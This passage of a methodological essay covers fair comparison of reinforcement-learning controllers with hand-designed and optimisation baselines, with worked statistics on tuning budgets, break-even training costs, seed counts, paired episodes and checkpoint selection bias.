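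On those seven problems, the average normalised score depended heavily on the agent, at 1.13 for Codex and 0.50 for Gemini. A human engineer's skill would affect a hand-designed baseline in the same way, but few papers report who designed theirs.

These programs also make the term "hand-designed" harder to apply. The controller for the falling film is easy to read. It summarises the wave near each jet by its average level, slope, curvature and latest value, waits 11 steps, which is roughly the time the wave takes to travel from the sensor, and then acts in proportion. But its weights, such as 0.9217264 for curvature, clearly came from a numerical search. One of the cylinder controllers contains a "learned vector" with a weight for every sensor reading, so it is close to a small linear policy fitted to data. The rules of the experiment allowed this because they banned only opaque learned policies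 such as neural networks.

Controllers written by a coding agent still count as hand-designed, as opposed to neural networks, because their structure is written down. But the agent, not an engineer, found that structure by repeated trials against the reward. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), a study of programs that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners, treats a coding agent as a randomized learning algorithm that takes a task description and a computing budget and returns a policy, while the language model stays unchanged. Each run starts in a fresh session without access to earlier attempts. One search by a coding agent is then comparable to one training run and should be repeated as many times. A benchmark should also state who or what wrote each controller and how many simulator steps were used in writing it.

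### What an equal budget could mean

Equal simulator steps is only one definition of an equal budget, and others can give very different results. Suppose testing one set of quadrotor gains takes 1,000 ten-second flights at 50 decisions a second, or 500,000 steps. The network's 200 million training steps would then be enough to test 400 sets of gains. If each side instead had 100 trials, and each trial of the network's settings were a full training run, the network would use 20 billion steps and the gains only 50 million.

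| Equal quantity | Reason to choose it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | Each side gets the same number of chances to find good settings | A trial can take seconds for a rule and hours for a network |
| Simulator steps | Data is scarce, as in experiments on real equipment | Calculation between steps and prior knowledge |
| Compute | A firm pays for processor time | Differences in hardware and in how well a method runs in parallel |
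| Expert hours | Staff time is often the largest cost | Differences in skill and work done for earlier projects |

Prior knowledge is the hardest thing to equalise. *Computationally efficient Gauss-Newton reinforcement learning for model predictive control* (2025) compares rolling-horizon optimisers, whose parameters reinforcement learning can adjust, with a neural network trained by TD3. It tunes TD3 by grid search and gives both sides a million steps. Even after training, the network did not come close to the optimiser's performance before any training. The optimiser started with a model of the system, and a million steps did not make up for the network's lack of one.

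*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review of automatic tuning, describes the same trade-off. Tuning a well-chosen control law may take tens of experiments where general reinforcement learning takes millions, because engineers have already built their knowledge into the structure. The review also notes that designing that structure can take considerable expertise. With only 50 experiments each, the network would have little chance, and with millions each, the hand-designed controller's eight gains would stop improving long before the budget ran out.

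The expert work behind a learned controller is also easy to miss. Kunapuli and colleagues found that the network flew well only after they tightened the position tolerance in its reward from 0.8 to 0.1, halving it every 50 million steps. The 30 minutes of training do not include the time it took to find this schedule.

The right definition of equality depends on the comparison. For the method question, it is sensible to let each side tune until its validation score stops improving, and then report the trials, steps, processor time and staff hours it used. A plot of score against budget is even better, because it shows whether the winner would still win with a tenth of the budget. For the system question, the tester should give both sides the same amount of whichever resource the firm is short of.

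Some experiments come close to this standard. Schulte and colleagues used Optuna to tune both the rolling-horizon optimiser and the learning algorithms, and they counted tuning time as part of learning time. *Learning in the Tropics* (2026), a scheduling study, goes further by tuning the timing parameter of every main baseline on separate problem instances, including the baseline that chooses at random. In the smallest setting with exact information, the learned policy beat the strongest tuned baseline on half of the test instances, but its average cost was 0.8% higher. Experimenters who tune this way also need to keep the tuning data separate from the test data, because choosing the best of many settings inflates the chosen setting's score on the tuning data.

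### Training cost and decision cost

A learned policy needs a great deal of calculation before it makes its first decision and very little afterwards. Rolling-horizon optimisation needs little preparation but solves a new problem at every step. Barati and Hu express the cost of a learned policy per episode as

C_train / N + C_infer

where C_train is the training time, C_infer is the time to run one episode and N is the number of episodes over which the policy is used. In gym-invmgmt, a 30-period episode takes 10.28 seconds with blind stochastic programming and 0.229 seconds with PPO-Transformer. Barati and Hu do not give training times, because they lack the logs for some of the older policies. If training took two hours, or 7,200 seconds, the two methods would use equal time when

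7,200 + 0.229N = 10.28N,

which gives N ≈ 716 episodes. The answer depends heavily on the rival:

| Rival of PPO-Transformer | Seconds per episode | Break-even episodes | Share of oracle's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind stochastic programming | 10.28 | 716 | 66% |
| Informed stochastic programming | 7.68 | 966 | 95% |
| Blind deterministic planning | 1.06 | About 8,660 | 49% |
| Blind (s,S) rule | 0.032 | Never | 61% |

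PPO-Transformer earns 75% of the oracle's profit. It receives demand information, so stochastic programming that also receives this information is a fairer comparison than the blind version, which doesn't. Barati and Hu report a 45-fold speed-up over the blind version, but the speed-up over the informed version is about 34-fold. The network saves time after 966 episodes, but a firm may gladly accept a few seconds of calculation to get the higher profit from informed stochastic programming.

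Each discarded training run also raises the break-even point. If finding good settings took 20 runs of two hours each, training would take 40 hours, and the network would need about 14,300 episodes to break even with blind stochastic programming.

Whether the saved time matters depends on the number of decisions and the deadline. Blind stochastic programming takes about a third of a second per decision, so the saving is unimportant for a single supply network that reorders once a day. A retailer running the same calculation for 100,000 products every night would need about nine and a half hours on one such machine, compared with about 13 minutes for PPO-Transformer. The retailer could also buy more machines, and a fair comparison would then weigh their cost against the cost of training.

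### One policy for many scenarios

PPO-Transformer was also at a disadvantage in gym-invmgmt. Barati and Hu trained one policy for each of the two supply networks, randomly varying demand patterns, customer behaviour and noise between episodes. They then tested that policy on every scenario for its network without retraining, while the optimisers could re-solve for each one. Barati and Hu call the learned policies' disadvantage a "generalization tax".

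Two graph-based controllers give a rough idea of its size. Both process the supply chain with the same kind of network. PPO-GNN was trained across many conditions, while GNN-IL learned to imitate the oracle and then trained further on steady demand alone.

| Controller | Steady demand | Changing demand | Demand that depends on past service |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-GNN (generalist) | 73% | 57% | 62% |
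| GNN-IL (specialist in steady demand) | 84% | 3% | 25% |

The specialist gains 11 points in the conditions it trained for and loses 54 when demand changes. Because only GNN-IL imitated the oracle, the 11 points do not cleanly measure how much performance a controller loses by training on all scenarios. An experimenter could measure that loss by training the same algorithm once on all scenarios and once on each scenario separately. At two hours a run, specialists for all 22 core scenarios would take 44 hours, compared with four hours for two generalists.

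Kunapuli and colleagues' quadrotor study took the opposite approach and optimised both controllers for each task. It also tested them on tasks they weren't optimised for. On the aerial manipulator, the network trained on looping curves scored 12.409 at hovering, about 1.5 below the network trained to hover. The geometric controller tuned on the curves scored 13.474, only about 0.25 below the version tuned for hovering. A hand-designed structure may be more useful to someone whose tasks keep changing than a comparison of controllers optimised for each task suggests.

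Both designs can be fair, but they test different things. A firm with one stable product line should compare specialists. A firm that needs one policy for thousands of changing products has good reason to test generalists, and should let the optimiser re-solve because the optimiser would do so in deployment. The report should then state that the learned score is for a generalist, because a specialist might have scored higher.

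### Controllers as people use them

A critic could object that tuning every baseline makes the comparison unrealistic. Many people fly quadrotors with the default firmware gains, and many shops use ordering rules that nobody has adjusted for years. A network that beat those controllers would improve on what people use now.

This is a fair answer to the system question, and an untuned controller belongs in the table when it is the one in service. But its owner could also tune it instead of leaving it as it is or replacing it with a network. For the aerial manipulator on the looping curves, replacing the hand-tuned controller with the network raises the reward by 0.127, while tuning the existing gains raises it by 0.298. On hovering, the network raises the reward by 0.965 and tuning raises it by 0.767, which is still most of the improvement.

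Tuning also takes little extra work for anyone who can make the comparison. Training a network requires a simulator and a numerical reward, and a tuning program can use both unchanged. An engineer without a simulator may reasonably keep cautious gains, since a bad setting could wreck the aircraft, but that engineer cannot safely train a network by trial and error either.

The objection is stronger where conditions change faster than anyone will retune the controller. Mateos-Bravo and colleagues recommend their best fixed setting only for known, stable workloads. If a firm's workloads shift every week and its staff never adjust the settings, the midpoint may be close to what the firm would run without a learned policy. An experimenter can test this by tuning the baseline on last month's workload and running it on this month's, then training and testing the learned policy on the same two months.

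A good table includes results for the hand-designed controller both as people use it and after tuning, with the budget for each. If the learned controller beats only the untuned version, the result supports replacing or tuning the current controller, but not the claim that reinforcement learning is the better method.

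## Choosing and reporting seeds

Two controllers can have the same information and the same tuning budget and still finish in the wrong order, because chance affects both training and testing. Experimenters measure the effect of chance by repeating the work with new training seeds and new evaluation seeds, and plenty of one kind does not make up for too few of the other. What an experimenter has to repeat depends on how the controller came about:

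| Controller | Where chance enters | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| (s,S) rule with fixed numbers | Test episodes | Episodes |
| Rule tuned by an automatic search | Search, test episodes | Searches, with episodes for each |
| Learned policy with fixed settings | Training, test episodes | Training runs, with episodes for each |
| Learned policy with settings from a search | Search, training, test episodes | Search and training together |

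The last row takes a lot of compute, so most researchers search once and repeat only the training. The variation in their results then reflects luck in training but not in the search. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for learning under safety limits, gives an example of what this can leave out. On a block-pushing task, lowering PPO's limit on each policy update from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of another method, FOCOPS. Extra training seeds at the old setting would only have confirmed FOCOPS's lead.

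### One run or ten

Suppose an experimenter trains R policies and tests each on M episodes. Write σ_T for the standard deviation between training runs and σ_E for the standard deviation between episodes of a single policy. If every policy meets new episodes, the average score has

variance = σ_T²/R + σ_E²/(R × M).

The square root of this variance is the standard error, which measures how far the average typically lies from its true value. Extra test episodes shrink only the second term. With σ_T = 10 and σ_E = 20, the results are:

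| Training runs | Episodes per run | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.2 |

An experimenter who trained one network and looked only at its 1,000 episodes would calculate a standard error of 20/√1000, or about 0.6. The true standard error is about 10, because another training run could easily produce a network that scores 10 points higher or lower. Spreading the same 1,000 episodes over ten networks reduces it to 3.2.

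Even with ten networks, treating all 1,000 episodes as independent would give an incorrect standard error of about 0.7, because each group of 100 episodes shares a network. A simple remedy is to average the episodes within each run and calculate the standard error from the ten averages.

The formula also helps to divide a budget. If one training run costs as much as k test episodes, the smallest error for the money comes from testing each policy on about

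M = (σ_E/σ_T) × √k

episodes. For k = 10,000, that is 200 episodes per policy. Anything left over is better spent on another training run.

The 0.6 is the right figure in one case, when a shopkeeper has already trained a network and will use that same network. The shopkeeper then needs to know how well that network performs, and how other training runs would have turned out is irrelevant. If the shop plans to retrain every month, however, the variation between runs matters again.

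### The same episodes for every method

Luck in the test episodes matters less when every method meets the same ones. Imagine two ordering rules that a shop tests on three demand sequences:

| Demand | Rule A | Rule B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly quiet | 110 | 105 | 5 |
| Mixed | 150 | 146 | 4 |
| Mostly busy | 190 | 184 | 6 |

Rule A leads by 5 on average. If the two rules had met separate sequences with this much variation, the standard error of that lead would be about 32, and the lead would mean nothing. But busy sequences raise both scores, so the differences hardly vary, and their average has a standard error of only 0.6. In general,

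Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

where the covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive if both methods tend to do well on the same episodes.

Pairing works only if the simulator gives both methods the same events. If demand and the controller's random choices come from one stream of random numbers, the two runs will get different demand as soon as one controller draws an extra number, so demand needs its own stream. When demand depends on past service, as in the goodwill scenarios of gym-invmgmt, even a separate stream can only partly match the demand sequences.

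Pairing the episodes also does not reduce the variation between training runs. With σ_T = 10 and ten runs each, the difference between two learned methods has a standard error of at least 4.5. For a learned method compared with a fixed heuristic, the minimum is 3.2, because only the learned method has training runs.

Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, paired the seeds for both training and testing. Their algorithm, TCIRL, must work out which hidden sequence of events changes how its environment behaves. They compared it with a version of Q-learning that was given the sequence. Q-learning keeps a table of estimated returns. They trained each method 50 times, tested every policy on the same 50 episodes, and calculated the difference in score between runs that started from the same random-number state. On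 a simulated medical task, TCIRL averaged 83.6 and Q-learning 83.7, with a 95% interval for the difference from −0.3 to 0.1.

Matching the training runs seems to have helped little there, since treating the two sets of runs as unrelated would give an interval of about the same width. This is probably because two learners soon choose different actions, after which the same random numbers lead to different events. Matching training seeds takes no extra effort, but an experimenter should not count on it to reduce the number of runs needed.

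Shared episodes also have a drawback. If all 50 policies run on the same 50 episodes and these happen to be easy, every score is too high, and more training runs will not correct the error. With σ_E = 20, this could leave an error of up to 2.8 in each method's score. Most of this error cancels when one method's score is subtracted from another's, so a paired design is better for ranking methods than for predicting how much profit any of them will make.

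### How many runs a claim needs

The number of runs should depend on the size of the lead that the experimenter hopes to establish. If σ is the standard deviation between runs, the difference between two averages of n runs has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A common standard is a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and detects a true difference Δ 80% of the time. For that, Δ must be about 2.8 standard errors, made up of 1.96 for the first requirement and 0.84 for the second. Solving for n gives

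n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ².

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book on training language models, applies this formula with a standard deviation of 0.05 (5 percentage points). The middle column gives the book's results. The last column drops the factor of 2 because a fixed heuristic has no training runs. It also assumes enough episodes to measure the heuristic precisely.

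| True lead | Runs of each of two learned methods | Runs of a learned method against a fixed heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 8 |
| 3 points | 44 | 22 |
| 2 points | 99 | 50 |

Halving the lead quadruples the number of runs needed. The σ in the formula must be the spread between independent runs with the same settings. Verma points out that neither the variation between checkpoints of one run nor the uncertainty from a limited set of test questions can replace it.

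With three runs each, an experimenter would detect a true 5-point lead only about 23% of the time. The test would require an observed lead of about 8 points, so any lead it detected would exaggerate the true one. A caption in Verma's book calls a 5-point gain "already defensible" at three seeds, which contradicts the formula in the same chapter.

Reducing the standard deviation, σ, can be more efficient than adding runs. In one of Verma's experiments, storing the model's weights in four bits each cut σ to about a third, which reduced the required runs from 56 to about seven. Verma had earlier concluded that this compression did not harm the model's quality, but withdrew the claim because it came from a single seed.

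The number of test episodes also needs planning. If each episode either succeeds or fails and the success rate is near one half, 36 episodes give a 95% margin of error of about ±16 percentage points, and 500 give about ±4. One training run can be enough for a measurement such as decision time, if the experimenter repeats the timing, because decision time depends little on which network the training produced.

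Small gains on many tasks can add up to evidence even when none is convincing alone. *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite reinforcement-learning algorithms. It started from strong public versions of SAC, and the rewritten programs scored higher on all nine tasks, with three training seeds each. But six of the nine gains were smaller than the combined standard deviation of the two versions. On a two-legged walking task, the return rose from 4,672 to 4,690, and by the formula, confirming a gain that small would take more than 4,000 runs of each version. Still, if each result were a coin toss, all nine would be gains only once in 512 times, provided the final runs were not used to choose the programs.

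### How uncertainty shrinks in practice

Few researchers know σ before they start. Tomilin and colleagues therefore measured how uncertainty falls with more seeds, training eight algorithms with 20 seeds on each of eight simulated robot tasks. The half-width of the 95% confidence interval for final reward and safety cost averaged about 90% of the mean at two seeds, 40% at three and 22% at five. They judged the gains beyond five seeds to be small and used ten for their main results.

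The interval narrows quickly at first partly because two or three runs give a poor estimate of the spread, and the standard t interval compensates with a large multiplier. For the same spread between runs, its half-width is 2.5 standard deviations at three runs, 1.2 at five, 0.7 at ten and 0.5 at 20. Going from five runs to 20 would normally cut the interval by more than half, which is very useful if two methods differ by 10%.

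On the hardest tasks, the intervals were still about 30% of the mean at 20 seeds, because the robot sometimes failed to learn anything useful. An appendix gives the same 30% for three tasks at ten seeds, so the exact figure is uncertain. On the two easiest tasks, ten seeds were enough to narrow the intervals to about 5% of the mean.

A few seeds can also produce a narrow interval by chance. On two tasks, the interval was narrower at three seeds than at 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. An experimenter who stopped at three seeds could not have known from those runs that later ones would vary more.

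Repeating runs has become much faster where the simulator runs on a graphics processor. One PPO run of 500 million steps on the benchmark's arm-reaching task took 13 minutes, so 20 seeds would take less than four and a half hours. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that their whole evaluation, which took two weeks on one processor, would have taken close to a year with the older benchmark they built on.

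### Averages that describe no run

An average is a poor summary when some runs succeed and others fail completely. Li and colleagues' study includes a rewritten version of DQN that learns to drive an underpowered car up a hill in MountainCar, a standard task. Each run either solves the task, with a return of about −130, or fails with a return of −200. The rewritten version averaged −178.6 on three seeds. On ten seeds, it averaged −144.9 and solved the task eight times, while the original DQN failed every time.

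If the true success rate is 80%, three seeds could give any of these results:

| Failures in three runs | Probability | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | −131 |
| 1 | 38% | −154 |
| 2 | 10% | −177 |
| 3 | 1% | −200 |

The first test happened to land in the third row. The success rate is a better summary. It was eight out of ten, with a 95% Wilson interval from 49% to 94%.

Li and colleagues added seeds for both methods in the MountainCar comparison, which is fair, but they kept three seeds on a robot pick-and-place task, where the returns were 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9. The average of 964.7 is 141 times the original algorithm's score, but none of the three runs scored close to it. The reported standard deviation of 1,359.5 comes from dividing by the number of runs, while the usual correction for small samples divides by one less and gives 1,665. A rule fixed in advance, such as ten seeds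 for any task where runs split into successes and failures, would have covered both tasks.

Corazza and colleagues avoid this problem by plotting the final score of every run. Q-learning without knowledge of the hidden sequence averaged 32.0 on the medical task, but its 50 scores split into a dense group of low scores and a wide range of higher ones. Half of these runs learned to trigger the beneficial change in most episodes. All 50 TCIRL runs did so, though the Wilson interval for the true success rate still extends down to 93%. With three successes in three runs, it would extend down to 44%.

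### Recommended statistics and current practice

Concern about seeds grew after Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) published *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They ran one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the seed. When they averaged the runs in two groups of five, the learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and the difference was statistically significant. Many papers at the time reported five runs or fewer.

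In *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer applied a sample-size calculation like the one above to reinforcement learning. They warned that a standard deviation estimated from a few runs tends to be too low, so the calculation gives too few runs. They also found that some tests based on the bootstrap, which resamples the observed runs, gave too many false positives in small samples.

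Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) turned to results that cover many tasks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They showed on a set of Atari games that rankings based on a few runs per game could easily be accidental, and recommended three tools:

- Interquartile mean: pool the normalised scores of all runs on all tasks, drop the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest. For scores of 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 4.6, the ordinary mean is 1.0 because of one extreme run, while the interquartile mean is 0.6.
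- Stratified bootstrap interval: for each task, draw as many runs as there are, allowing repeats, and recalculate the overall score. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.
- Performance profile: for every possible score, plot the share of runs that exceed it.

The interquartile mean resists extreme scores, so it can hide failures. On the ten MountainCar runs alone, it would discard both failures and give about −131. A performance profile would show that only 80% of runs exceeded −150, so it is worth reporting too wherever an occasional failure would be serious. The bootstrap cannot make up for missing runs, because with one run per task every resample is identical and the interval has zero width.

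The 2024 guide by Patterson and colleagues distinguishes a confidence interval for the average from a tolerance interval for individual runs. As the number of runs grows, the width of the confidence interval shrinks towards zero, while the tolerance interval settles at the range that covers most runs. Someone who can train only once needs the tolerance interval. For example, the range from the worst to the best of 46 runs contains at least 90% of all possible runs with 95% confidence.

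Papers from 2026 follow this advice to very different degrees:

| Study | Training runs per method and task | Uncertainty reported |
|---|---|---|
| Corazza and colleagues | 50 | Bootstrap intervals over runs, and a plot of every run |
| Tomilin and colleagues | 10 in the main results | 95% intervals over runs |
| Li and colleagues | 3 (10 for MountainCar) | Standard deviation over runs |
| Haines and Baisa | 1 | Significance tests over demand sequences |
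| Barati and Hu | 1 for many policies | Standard deviation over scenarios |

Even the careful studies leave gaps in their statistical analysis. Tomilin and colleagues summarise their results by counting the tasks on which each algorithm earned the highest reward while staying safe. The leader won eight tasks and the runner-up six, so a few close results could reverse the order, and they report no uncertainty interval for either count. Barati and Hu list repeated training, bootstrap intervals and paired tests as future work.

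### A spread across scenarios

The ± figures in gym-invmgmt are standard deviations over 22 scenarios, so they can make a consistent lead look like a tie. Suppose controller A scores 90, 60 and 30 in three scenarios and controller B scores 85, 55 and 25. A leads by 5 in every scenario, but the reported results would be 60 ± 30 and 55 ± 30, which overlap almost completely.

A small spread does not guarantee a reliable score either. PPO-Transformer's scores in the 22 scenarios come from two trained networks, so a lucky training run would raise many of them at once. Dividing the standard deviation by √22 would therefore not give a valid standard error for the method.

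Averaging over scenarios can also hide changes in the ranking. The table gives profit as a percentage of the oracle's for four controllers, including DAgger-B, a blind network that learned by imitating expert decisions:

| Controller | Steady demand (4 scenarios) | Changing demand (10) | Demand that depends on service (8) | All 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Transformer, informed | 74 | 77 | 71 | 75 |
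| Residual RL, informed | 87 | 68 | 73 | 73 |
| (s,S) rule, blind | 86 | 51 | 61 | 61 |
| DAgger-B, blind | 95 | 33 | 59 | 53 |

DAgger-B ranks last overall but first by a clear margin when demand is steady. The (s,S) rule scores 14 points below PPO-Transformer overall but 12 points above it under steady demand, despite having less information. The overall winner would be the worst of the four for a firm with stable sales.

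Even which controller ranks first depends on how many scenarios of each type the benchmark contains. Ten of the 22 scenarios have changing demand, where PPO-Transformer does best. If the three groups counted equally, residual RL would lead by 76 to 74. A benchmark should therefore report the results for each group and the weights behind its average, so that a firm can reweight the results to match the conditions it expects.

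## Choosing which checkpoint to report

Each training run produces a series of policies, and a results table usually shows only one of them. Performance can fall during training, so the reported score depends on the rule for choosing that policy.

A policy can get worse during training because each update relies on an estimate from a limited sample of episodes. After a bad update, the worse policy collects the data for the next one, and it doesn't always recover. In *Credit Where It Matters*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained language models to do tasks by typing commands into a terminal. With GRPO, a common algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task, rewards rose and then lost much of the gain. In 43 of the last 45 updates of one run, the training signal was exactly zero, so further training could not repair the policy.

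### Three selection rules

Echevarrieta and colleagues reviewed popular software libraries and found three rules in use:

- Last policy: report whatever policy exists when training stops. Stable Baselines3, a widely used library, does this by default.
- Best on training episodes: after each update, average the returns of the most recent training episodes, and keep the policy with the highest average.
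- Best on validation episodes: pause training at intervals, run the current policy on separate episodes, and keep the policy with the highest average.

Unlike validation, training episodes need no extra simulation, but they give a poor estimate of the current policy's performance. An average over the last 50 episodes mixes results from the current policy with results from several earlier ones, and includes the random actions the algorithm takes to explore. In Echevarrieta and colleagues' plots, these averages tend to rise smoothly, and a drop in performance shows up late or hardly at all.

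Validation works best if every checkpoint is tested on the same episodes, for the same reason that competing methods should be. Stable Baselines3 draws new starting states at each evaluation by default, so a checkpoint can score highest because its starting states were easy.

### How often each rule finds a good policy

Echevarrieta and colleagues tested the three rules on seven simulated control tasks, including a lunar lander and several walking robots. They trained PPO with 30 seeds on each task. They measured how good each policy really was by running it from the same 500 starting states, which were different from those used for validation. Each validation check used only five episodes, and the checks together took about 20% as much computation as training.

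They scored each rule by its accuracy:

(chosen policy − worst policy) / (best policy − worst policy).

Across early, middle and late training on each task, the last policy had a median accuracy of at least 0.75 in 20 of the 21 cases. The exception was early training on a four-legged robot, where its median was below 0.25. The policy chosen by validation had a median accuracy of at least 0.75 in all 21 cases.

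From these figures, the last policy usually seems good enough, but it looks much worse when the rules are compared directly. Echevarrieta and colleagues grouped the comparisons by degradation, which measures how far the current policy has fallen from the best one so far. Degradation is 0 if the current policy is the best so far and 1 if it is no better than the average of all policies so far. The table leaves out ties.

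| Degradation | Validation beats last policy | Validation beats training episodes | Training episodes beat last policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 66% | 75% | 44% |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 95% | 88% | 61% |
| Above 0.75 | 100% | 92% | 80% |

The two results are compatible because a win may be by a single point, while an accuracy of 0.75 allows a large loss in score. If the worst policy in a run scores 0 and the best scores 4,000, a policy that scores 3,000 has an accuracy of 0.75. Many benchmark papers report leads far smaller than that 25% shortfall.

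The 100% in the bottom row is also weaker evidence for validation than the 66% in the top row. The bottom row contains only runs whose last policy had fallen most of the way from the best to the average, so almost any sensible choice of checkpoint would beat it. In the top row, the last policy was still close to the best, so it was harder to beat.

The study's design favours validation in two ways. Echevarrieta and colleagues chose validation's settings from 24 combinations by their accuracy in the same experiment, while the last-policy rule has no settings to choose. The percentages in the table also compare the rules after equal amounts of training, so they exclude the extra time validation takes. The accuracy scores do account for that time, by comparing validation with the best policy that further training could have reached in it. The study covers only PPO, and other algorithms may degrade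 more or less.

Reporting the last policy is reasonable on a task like the lunar lander, where median degradation was only 0.02. On a two-legged walking task the median was 0.44, so validation is worth the effort there. An experimenter can tell which case applies by plotting the unsmoothed validation score of each checkpoint. A moving average can hide both the peak and the drop after it.

### Why the best score is too high

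Validation helps to find a good policy, but the winning score overstates how good that policy is, which statisticians call selection bias. Suppose a run has 20 checkpoints, each with a true score of 100, and their validation scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 105.6 on average, and the extra 5.6 points are due entirely to luck.

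For scores that follow a bell curve, the average excess is the standard error multiplied by a number that depends only on how many candidates there are:

| Equally good candidates | Multiplier | Excess with a standard error of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.5 |
| 400 | 2.97 | 8.9 |

A hand-designed rule that also has a true score of 100, tested once with fixed settings, would average 100, so the network would seem 5.6 points better even though the two are equally good. More training runs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error, because the score of each run's best checkpoint is too high by the same amount on average.

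Checkpoints differ in quality, so the winner is usually better than average as well as lucky. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 4 and the standard error is still 3. The validation scores then have a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²) = 5, and the best of 20 is about 9.3 points above the average checkpoint. Of that lead, 16/25, or about 6.0 points, is real, and the other 3.4 or so are luck. Choosing by validation score was worthwhile, but the experimenter should not report that score as the policy's performance.

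Evaluating every checkpoint on the same episodes reduces the excess, because luck that raises all the scores together does not affect which checkpoint scores highest. If half the variance in each score is shared, the excess in the first example falls from 5.6 points to 4.0.

### Select on one set of episodes, score on another

The remedy is to choose the checkpoint on validation episodes and then run the chosen policy on separate test episodes. Any luck that helped it get selected does not carry over to the new episodes, so its average there is an unbiased estimate of its performance. This requires few extra episodes because only one policy per run needs testing. With 20 checkpoints and 100 validation episodes each, validation takes 2,000 episodes, and a 500-episode test adds 25%.

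The test episodes should not influence any decision. If the experimenter sees a disappointing test score, picks another checkpoint and tests again, the test set has become a second validation set. Reporting the last policy at a step count fixed in advance requires no separate validation set, but choosing where to stop after looking at the test curve also selects a checkpoint using test results.

Li and colleagues applied this correction in their search for better reinforcement-learning algorithms. Their candidates were programs rather than checkpoints, but the bias works the same way. They recognised that each winner's score was too high because it was a maximum, so for PPO and DQN they evaluated the nine winners again and reported the new scores. Seven of the nine scores fell, by between 0.001 and 0.071 on a scale where a very good score is close to 1, and the other two rose.

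Chance alone would produce at least seven drops out of nine about 9% of the time, so this is modest evidence of the bias. The drops may also understate the bias, because Li and colleagues' standard protocol uses the same three training seeds for every full evaluation, and some of the original luck may have carried over.

If a separate test is no longer possible, an experimenter can at least check whether the conclusions depend on the selection rule. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) does this for four ways of training language models on mathematics and programming. The methods differ in where they branch a written solution into alternative continuations. Two are new and two are baselines. The researchers recalculated every result under three rules:

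- Best average: the checkpoint with the highest average over all the benchmarks in a subject. The main results use this rule.
- Best per benchmark: a separate checkpoint for each benchmark.
- Fixed budget: the checkpoint at the same training step for every method.

One of the new methods had the highest mathematics average on all three main models under every rule, but smaller differences between methods changed with the rule. On the OLMo model, one new method led the other by 23.3% to 22.2% under the best-average rule, but both scored 21.2% with a fixed budget. On the programming tasks for the Qwen model, changing the rule moved the overall lead from a new method to a baseline.

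Choosing the best checkpoint for each benchmark, rather than the one at the fixed budget, raised the baselines' scores by an average of 1.98 points and the new methods' scores by 1.71. The choice therefore did not create the new methods' lead. But it does produce rows of scores that no single model achieved, because a row can combine results from three checkpoints.

The best-average scores are still too high because the researchers selected checkpoints and scored them on the same problems. The researchers also had more checkpoints to choose from for some methods than for others. In the OLMo mathematics runs, with an evaluation every 20 steps, one baseline trained for 460 steps and had 23 candidates, while one new method trained for 340 steps and had 17. This difference favors the baseline, but it could as easily have favored the new method.

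### How many validation episodes are enough

Choosing a checkpoint with a small validation set inflates the winning score and often leads to the wrong policy. Verma describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when it was expanded from 36 samples to 500. With 36 samples, the margin of error is about ±16 points, which can easily hide a real difference between checkpoints.

Suppose one checkpoint succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%. With 36 independent episodes each, the worse one comes out ahead about one time in five. With 500 episodes, this happens less than once in a thousand times. The problem grows with the number of candidates:

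| One checkpoint at 60%, nineteen at 50% | 36 episodes each | 500 episodes each |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing the best checkpoint | About 29% | About 99% |

If all 20 checkpoints had a true success rate of 50%, the best validation score with 36 episodes would be about 66%.

Echevarrieta and colleagues nevertheless got good results with only five episodes per check. Their returns vary continuously, so each episode gives more information than a success or a failure would, and many of the policies in a run differ greatly. The five-episode ranking of all policies in a run correlated with the 500-episode ranking at 0.84 on the lunar lander and 0.98 on a hopping robot (1 would mean an identical order). But these rankings include the very poor policies from early training, which are easy to tell apart from the rest, and it is harder to put the best few in the right order.

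They also found that, with a fixed validation budget, running more episodes per check means checking less often, so a good policy can appear and disappear between checks. One way to avoid this is to validate in two stages. An experimenter with 2,000 episodes could run 20 checkpoints on 50 episodes each, then run the best four on another 250 each. Li and colleagues narrowed about 230 programs to five in a similar way, with longer training and more episodes at each stage.

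Validation episodes should also resemble the test. Li, Cai and colleagues chose every method's checkpoint on held-out tasks from the training collection and kept the benchmark, Terminal-Bench, for the final score. This is fair to GRPO because if a run later deteriorated, an earlier checkpoint can represent it. But the validation sets had only 54 to 65 tasks. With one attempt per task and a success rate near one half, the margin of error would be about ±12 or 13 points.

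In one setting, the GRPO checkpoint chosen in this way solved 11.1% of the benchmark tasks, while the starting model solved 15.3%. The validation set may have been too small to identify the best checkpoint reliably, or its tasks may have rewarded skills that the benchmark did not. The starting model should be among the candidates, because a firm could use it instead of the trained one. The new method solved 25.2%, which is 14.1 percentage points more than GRPO but only 10.0 more than the starting model.

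### The same rule for tuned controllers

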